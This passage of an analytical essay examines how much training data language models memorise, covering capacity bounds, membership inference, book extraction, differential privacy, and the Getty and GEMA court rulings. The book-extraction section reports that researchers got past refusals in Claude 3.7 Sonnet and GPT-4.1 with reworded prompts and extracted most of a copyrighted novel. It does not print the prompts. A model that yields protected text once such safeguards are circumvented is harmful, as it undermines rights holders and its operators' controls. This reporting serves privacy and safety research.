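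Removing duplicates also makes the test unusually favourable. Ordinary training data contain repeated passages, and *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* found that the amount of training text that can be extracted grows significantly with the number of copies, the size of the model and the length of the prompt. Morris and colleagues kept only one copy of each passage, used small networks and could only use prompts shorter than 64 tokens. All three choices lower the extraction rate, so their result doesn't extend to large commercial models. Researchers have extracted almost entire books from some of those models.

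Deduplication removes identical sequences but leaves near-copies, such as web pages that carry the same legal notice with a different company name. If one version is in the training data and another is in the unseen sample, completing the unseen one counts as generalisation even if the network has stored the notice.

### Telling whether a sequence was in the training data

Membership inference tests only whether a given sequence was in the training data. Morris and colleagues used a simple method that labels a sequence as training data if the network's loss on it is below a cutoff. The method's F1 score combines the share of these labels that are correct with the share of training sequences it finds. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 in their tests is equivalent to guessing.

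Membership inference always scored higher than extraction, in some cases reaching 0.97 when no sequences could be extracted. Extraction requires far more information. The last 32 tokens of a sequence carry about 160 bits at 5 bits per token, while a yes-or-no answer about membership carries at most one bit.

For networks of a given size, the score fell as the dataset grew. Morris and colleagues fitted the curve

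F1 = ½ × [1 + 1.34 × σ(−0.034 × (r − 33.14))],

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). The 2025 version prints r as capacity divided by dataset size, which must be upside down. With that definition, r approaches zero as the dataset grows, and the formula gives a score slightly above 1. Morris and colleagues themselves say that the score should approach 0.5, which it does if r is dataset size divided by capacity.

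The dataset sizes in their test confirm this. Solving the formula for scores of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 gives r = 107, 48 and 12, a ratio of about 8.9 to 4.0 to 1. The sizes of the datasets they chose for those scores are in a ratio of about 9.1 to 4.1 to 1. The printed version of the formula would put the sizes in the opposite order.

However, the values of r can't be ratios of bits to bits, so the fitted constants must rest on some other unit. For the dataset of 18.9 million sequences in the table below to contain 12 times the larger network's capacity, each token would have to carry about 56 bits, but even a uniform code over GPT-2's vocabulary needs only 15.6 bits per token. At 5 bits per token, the three datasets for the larger network would contain about 1.1, 4.4 and 9.7 times its capacity.

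Morris and colleagues fitted the curve on small networks and tested it on two larger ones:

| Parameters | Training sequences | Predicted F1 | Observed F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.56 billion | 170.7 million | 0.55 | 0.546 |
| 1.56 billion | 76.8 million | 0.75 | 0.711 |
| 1.56 billion | 18.9 million | 0.95 | 0.959 |
| 124 million | 13.6 million | 0.55 | 0.534 |
| 124 million | 6.1 million | 0.75 | 0.657 |
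| 124 million | 1.5 million | 0.95 | 0.980 |

The paper describes its predictions as generally within 1.5 points, out of a perfect score of 100. Only two of the six are that close, and a third is just outside that range. The two predictions of 75 points were too high by 4 and 9 points. The formula still correctly predicts the overall decline in a network many times larger than those used to fit it, which is good evidence that the ratio of data to capacity matters.

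The largest dataset in the table has about 7 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues note that current language models train on 100 or more, and the formula predicts a score of 0.5 at that ratio. This prediction applies only to their method, which uses the same loss cutoff for every sequence. An ordinary sentence that wasn't in the training data can have a lower loss than a strange one that was, and then no single cutoff can classify both correctly.

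A stronger method, LiRA, compares the model's output on each sequence with other models' outputs on it. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) tested LiRA with 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of a pool of web text. It found that membership inference can succeed on language models trained with the amount of text usually recommended for their size, about 20 tokens per parameter. Morris and colleagues' formula predicts that membership inference would do no better than guessing on such models.

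Success in such tests can still exaggerate the practical risk. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA's precision, the share of candidates it labels as members that are members, drops substantially when models are trained to avoid overfitting and few candidates are members. LiRA's ranking of candidates from most to least likely to be members remained informative.

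A more serious problem is that a low average can hide sequences the network has stored almost in full. Suppose a network stores 300 bits about each of 1,000 training sequences and nothing about the other 999,000. For a 64-token sequence, 300 bits could be nearly all of the information it contains. The average is still only 0.3 bits per sequence, and a method scored over the whole dataset would do little better than guessing.

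Models memorise real examples unevenly. In Morris and colleagues' text experiments, the most strongly memorised sequences tended to contain rare tokens, often from languages other than English. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues cite an audit of medical-imaging models in which membership inference barely beat chance overall but was almost perfect for some patients, disproportionately from under-represented groups.

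## What a capacity figure can bound about particular examples

A low average can hide a few passages that a network has stored almost in full, and arguments from total capacity have the same weakness. Having weights far smaller than the training data limits how much of the data a model can store, but the model may still contain copies of some passages. The difference in size is therefore not enough to show that a model contains no copies of its training data, though people often cite it as proof.

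### The budget for 15 trillion tokens

Take a model with 8 billion parameters and a training set of 15 trillion tokens, roughly what Meta used for Llama 3.1. At the 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, it could hold

8 × 10⁹ × 3.6 = 28.8 × 10⁹ bits,

which is 28.8 gigabits or 3.6 GB. That is about 0.002 bits per training token. Suppose that each token of a typical passage carries 3 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language supplies. (The 3 is an assumption, and the true figure depends on the text and the reference model.) The model could then store 9.6 billion tokens word for word, about one in every 1,560.

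But nothing forces the model to divide its capacity evenly. A novel of 130,000 tokens needs 130,000 × 3 = 390,000 bits, or about 0.4 megabits, so about 74,000 novels would fit. The model can't have stored most of its training text, yet it has ample room for any one novel in it. The file-size bound for 16-bit weights gives larger numbers and the same conclusion:

| | Measured capacity (3.6 bits per parameter) | File-size bound (16 bits per parameter) |
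| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 28.8 gigabits | 128 gigabits |
| Average per training token | 0.0019 bits | 0.0085 bits |
| Text stored at 3 bits per token | 9.6 billion tokens | 42.7 billion tokens |
| Share of the training set | 0.064% | 0.28% |
| Novels of 130,000 tokens | 74,000 | 328,000 |

Only the right-hand column, the file-size bound, is a proven ceiling. The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter is a lower bound, measured on networks with up to about 20 million parameters. Using it as a ceiling here assumes that capacity per parameter stays the same in a network 400 times larger, and that no other training method stores more. Anyone arguing that most of the training set is not in the weights can avoid both assumptions by using the file-size bound.

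A network needs to store a repeated passage only once, so repetition raises the share of the training set that its weights could hold. If every passage appeared ten times, the file-size bound would be 2.8% of the training set instead of 0.28%.

Repetition also affects how much of its capacity a model uses. Allen-Zhu and Li's networks stored 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures to each fact and 1 bit after 100. If novels were stored like the biographies in that experiment, an 8-billion-parameter model would need 1,000 exposures to each of 41,000 novels to reach 2 bits per parameter. Those exposures would total 5.3 trillion tokens, over a third of the training set. Much of the text in real training sets appears only once or a few times, so a model probably stores far fewer whole books than would fit.

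Size alone could rule out memorisation of a particular novel only in a tiny network. At 16 bits per weight, a novel of 390,000 bits fits in about 24,400 weights. Even for a network smaller than that, the bound limits only the average amount stored across possible novels.

### Books that models have stored

Repetition is the best-known reason why models store some passages and not others. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* describes a log-linear relation, in which each tenfold increase in the number of copies adds roughly the same amount to the share of text that one can extract. In *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found that models not asked for any particular sequence generated one with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often, on average, as one with a single copy.

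Published novels can have many copies online, along with quotations, reviews and study guides. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 200 books on 14 models in more than 3,000 experiments. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would generate exactly the next 50. Because the models' weights are public, the researchers could compute this probability without generating any text.

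Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, either in whole or in part. The main exception was Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters. In the first version of the study, it assigned the correct continuation a probability of at least 1/2 for 42% of the first Harry Potter book. A probability of 1/2 means that the 50-token continuation has a codelength of 1 bit. At the assumed 3 bits per token, a model that had learned only the language would need about 150 bits.

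Cooper and colleagues also extracted the whole of that book from Llama 3.1 70B, almost word for word, by prompting it with only the first few words. The method makes no random choices, so luck in sampling can't explain the result. The prompt can't explain it either, because ten tokens from this model's vocabulary carry at most 170 bits, while specifying the book's roughly 100,000 tokens takes around 300,000 bits beyond what general knowledge of the language provides. Nearly all of those bits must have come from the weights, where they would take up about a millionth of the model's capacity at 3.6 bits per parameter.

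The average budget is a poor guide to how much of one book a model stores. Llama 1 65B is almost the same size as Llama 3.1 70B, but Meta trained it on only 1.4 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, its budget was about 0.17 bits per training token, ten times that of the newer model. Yet it reached the same 1/2 threshold for only 4.4% of the Harry Potter book, while Llama 3.1 70B did so for almost ten times as much. The newer training set may have contained more copies of the book or more quotations from it, but Meta hasn't published enough detail to check.

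Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested commercial models in *Extracting books from production language models*. They gave each model the opening of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more. Counting only long near-verbatim passages, they recovered 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3% from xAI's Grok 3. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 complied only after the researchers found wordings that got around their safeguards. Claude then produced 95.8% of the book, while GPT-4.1 produced 4.0% before refusing to continue.

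We can infer little from the GPT-4.1 result about what the model's weights hold. Extraction gives a lower bound on storage, and a refusal can keep that bound low however much the model has stored. Without access to GPT-4.1's weights or full token probabilities, outside researchers can't calculate the codelength of the rest of the book.

### Why rare examples are worth storing

Networks also store unusual examples that appear only once in the training data, which repetition doesn't explain. Vitaly Feldman offered a reason in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2020). He considers a learner that has to label examples from many groups of unequal size, such as photographs of different bird species. If a species has only one photograph in the training set, that photograph is the only evidence of how to label that species. A learner that treats it as noise will probably mislabel the next bird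 of that species.

When a learner ignores an example that is the only one from its group, the effect on its accuracy depends on how often that group turns up again. Suppose a training set has a million examples, of which 200,000 are the only ones from their group. If each of these groups makes up one in a million of all cases, together they account for 20% of new cases, and a learner that ignored them could get all of those wrong. If each makes up only one in a billion, together they account for 0.02%, and ignoring them would hardly affect accuracy.

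A single example doesn't reveal which kind of group it came from. When group sizes have a long tail, enough of the groups seen once are likely to come up again that the learner does best by fitting all the single examples, including some that will never be useful. Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ₁ × (expected number of single examples the learner gets wrong),

where τ₁ is the expected share of new cases that come from a group, given that the group supplied exactly one training example. For long-tailed data with n training examples, τ₁ is at least a constant fraction of 1/n. The cost of not memorising can then be a noticeable share of all new cases.

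Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang tested this on image classifiers in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They measured how strongly a network had memorised a training image by how much including that image in training raised the network's chance of labelling it correctly. Removing the memorised images from the training set lowered accuracy on new images. For many of the memorised images, Feldman and Zhang found a similar test image that the network labelled correctly only because it had trained on the memorised one.

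The theorem is about labels, which take few bits, so it doesn't show that a language model has to keep a rare document word for word. Brown and colleagues later came closer to that by showing that a learner may have to keep irrelevant details when it can't yet tell which ones are irrelevant. Both results suggest that a network with limited capacity won't necessarily use all of it for common material.

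### Secrets of a few dozen bits

A random 16-digit number carries log₂ 10^16, or about 53 bits, which would fit in four 16-bit weights or in 15 parameters at 3.6 bits each. A real payment card number carries less, because its first digits identify the issuer and its last is a check digit. The 28.8-gigabit capacity could hold 540 million random 16-digit numbers, and even a network with a million parameters could hold 68,000. A realistic limit on total capacity therefore cannot show that a model has not stored a particular password, telephone number or account number.

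A few exposures may also be enough for a network to store an example. Tan and colleagues trained adapters for three passes over a dataset that contained an eight-digit code 16 times, and the adapters stored most of the code.

Partial storage can also be harmful. If the weights store 40 of the 53 bits, about 13 remain, which leaves an attacker with roughly 9,000 equally likely candidates instead of 10^16. A computer can try that many in moments if attempts are unlimited. For a novel, 40 bits would be a negligible fraction of the text's information.

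### Limiting each example's influence

Differential privacy gives a guarantee for each example. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced it in *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2006). It applies to a randomised training procedure and compares any two datasets, D and D′, that differ in one example. For every set S of possible final weights, the procedure must satisfy

Pr[weights from D are in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[weights from D′ are in S] + δ.

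The numbers ε and δ measure how much privacy may be lost in training, and smaller values mean stronger protection. If both are zero, the weights can't depend on the data.

The guarantee translates directly into codelength. Suppose δ is zero and an attacker knows every training example except one, which contains a random 16-digit number. By Bayes' rule, seeing the weights can multiply the probability of any candidate by at most e^ε. The codelength of the number can therefore fall by at most

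log₂ e^ε ≈ 1.44ε bits.

With ε = 2, the weights reduce the 53 bits by at most 2.9, and the attacker's first guess has at most a 7.4 in 10^16 chance of being right. A nonzero δ adds at most δ to that chance.

The usual way to train a network under this guarantee comes from *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, Chu and colleagues, 2016). At each step, the program separately computes the change each example would make to the weights. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed length, adds the changes together, and adds random noise. The fixed length limits how far any one example can move the weights, and the noise makes it hard to tell whether that example was in the training data.

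Differential privacy limits how much a model can store about each sequence, while capacity limits the total. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, divided into sequences of 1,024 tokens, has about 14.6 billion sequences. A privacy guarantee with ε = 2 would allow the weights to hold 2.9 bits about each one, or 42 gigabits in total, which is more than the measured capacity of 28.8 gigabits. The guarantee would still prevent the model from storing any one sequence in full.

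Differential privacy protects repeated text much less. If k examples contain the same number, the limit on the saving grows to k × 1.44ε bits. With ε = 2, a 53-bit number that appears in 19 examples has no guaranteed protection, because the limit is about 55 bits. Nor would the guarantee stop a model from learning a famous novel whose text is scattered over thousands of web pages.

Feldman's argument also implies that a procedure which can't respond much to a single example will do worse on groups with only one example. Google's VaultGemma (2025), a language model with a billion parameters, has a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10^(−10) for each 1,024-token sequence. Google detected no memorisation in it, but it performed similarly on standard tests to ordinary models from about five years earlier.

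### Getty Images v Stability AI

Courts in London and Munich have considered whether trained weights contain copies of protected works. In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited*, decided by the High Court of Justice in London on 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted a capacity argument as part of the evidence. Getty Images, a picture agency, had sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion.

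Professor Brox, an expert witness, compared the size of LAION-5B, a dataset used in training, with that of the weights of the first versions of Stable Diffusion. The dataset takes up about 220 TB and the weight file 3.44 GB. Brox concluded that the weights could not store all the training images. Nobody challenged this evidence, so the judge accepted it.

The argument is sound as a claim about all the images. The dataset is about 64,000 times the size of the weights. LAION-5B lists about 5.85 billion images, so the weight file has fewer than 5 bits per image, which is far too little for a picture. But a 3.44 GB file could hold about 91,000 images at the dataset's average size, so the comparison does not establish whether the weights contain a particular photograph.

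The experts agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce images nearly identical to training images. A technical primer that both sides accepted explained that a network can use most of its weights for general patterns and some to memorise individual images. It gave duplication in the training data as the presumed main cause of memorisation.

The judge did not have to decide whether Stable Diffusion had memorised any of Getty's photographs, because Getty did not allege that it had. Getty accepted that the weights were not copies of its works and did not contain any, and the court had no evidence that the model had memorised any of them. Getty had also dropped its claim about copying during training, because it lacked evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

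The remaining copyright claim depended on the meaning of "infringing copy" in the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988. The Act restricts importing and distributing infringing copies, which it defines to include an imported article if making it in the United Kingdom would have infringed copyright. Getty argued that the weights met this definition because making them involved copying its photographs, even if no copy remained in the weights.

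Smith agreed with Getty that an intangible article such as a downloaded file can be an infringing copy, but she held that the article must have contained a copy at some point. She contrasted the weights with a memory chip in an earlier case, which counted as an infringing copy only for the fraction of a second that it held the copied data. She found that Stable Diffusion's weights had never held a copy, so the claim failed. The capacity evidence supported her description of the model, but Getty's concession and her reading of the Act decided the issue.

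Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that Getty would take its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026. Burges Salmon, another law firm, expects a key question to be whether a model must store a copy of a work to count as an infringing copy. If the court accepts Getty's reading of the Act, Stability could be liable even though the weights contain no copies, and the weights' capacity would be irrelevant to that claim.

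### GEMA v OpenAI

A week after the London judgment, a Munich court reached a different conclusion about a language model. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, had sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine German songs. In its judgment of 11 November 2025, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the regional court (LG München I) treated memorisation in the weights as reproduction under German copyright law.

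The evidence concerned particular texts, unlike the size comparison in London. Both sides accepted that the lyrics had been in the training data of OpenAI's models 4 and 4o. GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot simple questions, such as what the lyrics of a named song were, and it gave them the lyrics with some changes, without searching the web.

According to PwC's *LG München*, a summary of the ruling, the court ruled out chance because the lyrics were too long and complex. The experiments with random sequences rely on the same reasoning. If a lyric has 300 tokens and each carries 3 bits that general knowledge of the language doesn't supply, a model that had stored nothing about the lyric would produce it with a probability of about 2^(−900). Counting the chatbot's altered versions as matches makes a chance match somewhat more probable, but still very unlikely. The prompts could have supplied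 very little of the text, since they contained the titles and none of the lyrics.

According to the editors' headnotes to the published judgment, nobody has to identify a separate set of data in the model that corresponds to the work. It is enough that the work is fixed in the parameters and that people can perceive it indirectly, through the output. According to PwC, it also makes no difference that the work is stored as probability values. The headnotes base the finding of memorisation on a comparison of the output with the original, and don't mention the total capacity of the weights.

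Förster (2026) cites two legal scholars who disagree about the ruling. Hofmann finds it convincing at its core, while Peukert objects that model parameters do not represent any particular work. Peukert's objection is weak as a claim about information. Two weights can jointly determine a number even if neither reveals anything about it alone, so a text can be recoverable from the weights even if no single weight belongs to it. Counting bits can't settle whether copyright law should call text stored this way a copy.

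The judgment is not final. Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI* lists the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the first court referred to C-250/25, a Hungarian case before the European Court of Justice that was expected to clarify some of the same questions.

### GEMA v Suno

The same Munich court applied its approach to music on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. LG München I (2026) ordered Suno to stop reproducing five songs and the chorus of a sixth, including by storing them in Germany "in the form of parameters or other data structures". The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the court compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which discard some detail but still count as copies, and says the decision directly contradicts the London one.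 The two decisions conflict less than that suggests, because GEMA set out to prove that the model had memorised its songs, while Getty had conceded the point.

The prompts in the Suno case contained more information than those in the OpenAI case. GEMA's side entered each song's original lyrics, title and musical style, but gave no instructions about melody or harmony. They ran the same prompt 176 times for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" and 124 times for "Big in Japan" and, by GEMA's account, submitted the output that showed the infringement most clearly.

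Choosing the best of many outputs can make a chance match look like memorisation. Each prompt produced two recordings, so 176 prompts gave 352. Picking the best one multiplies the probability of a chance match by at most 352, or about 8.5 bits (log₂ 352). If a melody has 100 notes and each carries even one bit that the style doesn't determine, a chance match is still practically impossible.

The lyrics are harder to allow for. GEMA argued that they affect only which syllables the melody stresses, but they might also suggest phrase lengths, repeats and a typical rhythm. One could measure their effect by giving the same lyrics to a similar model that was never trained on the songs and comparing its melodies with the originals.
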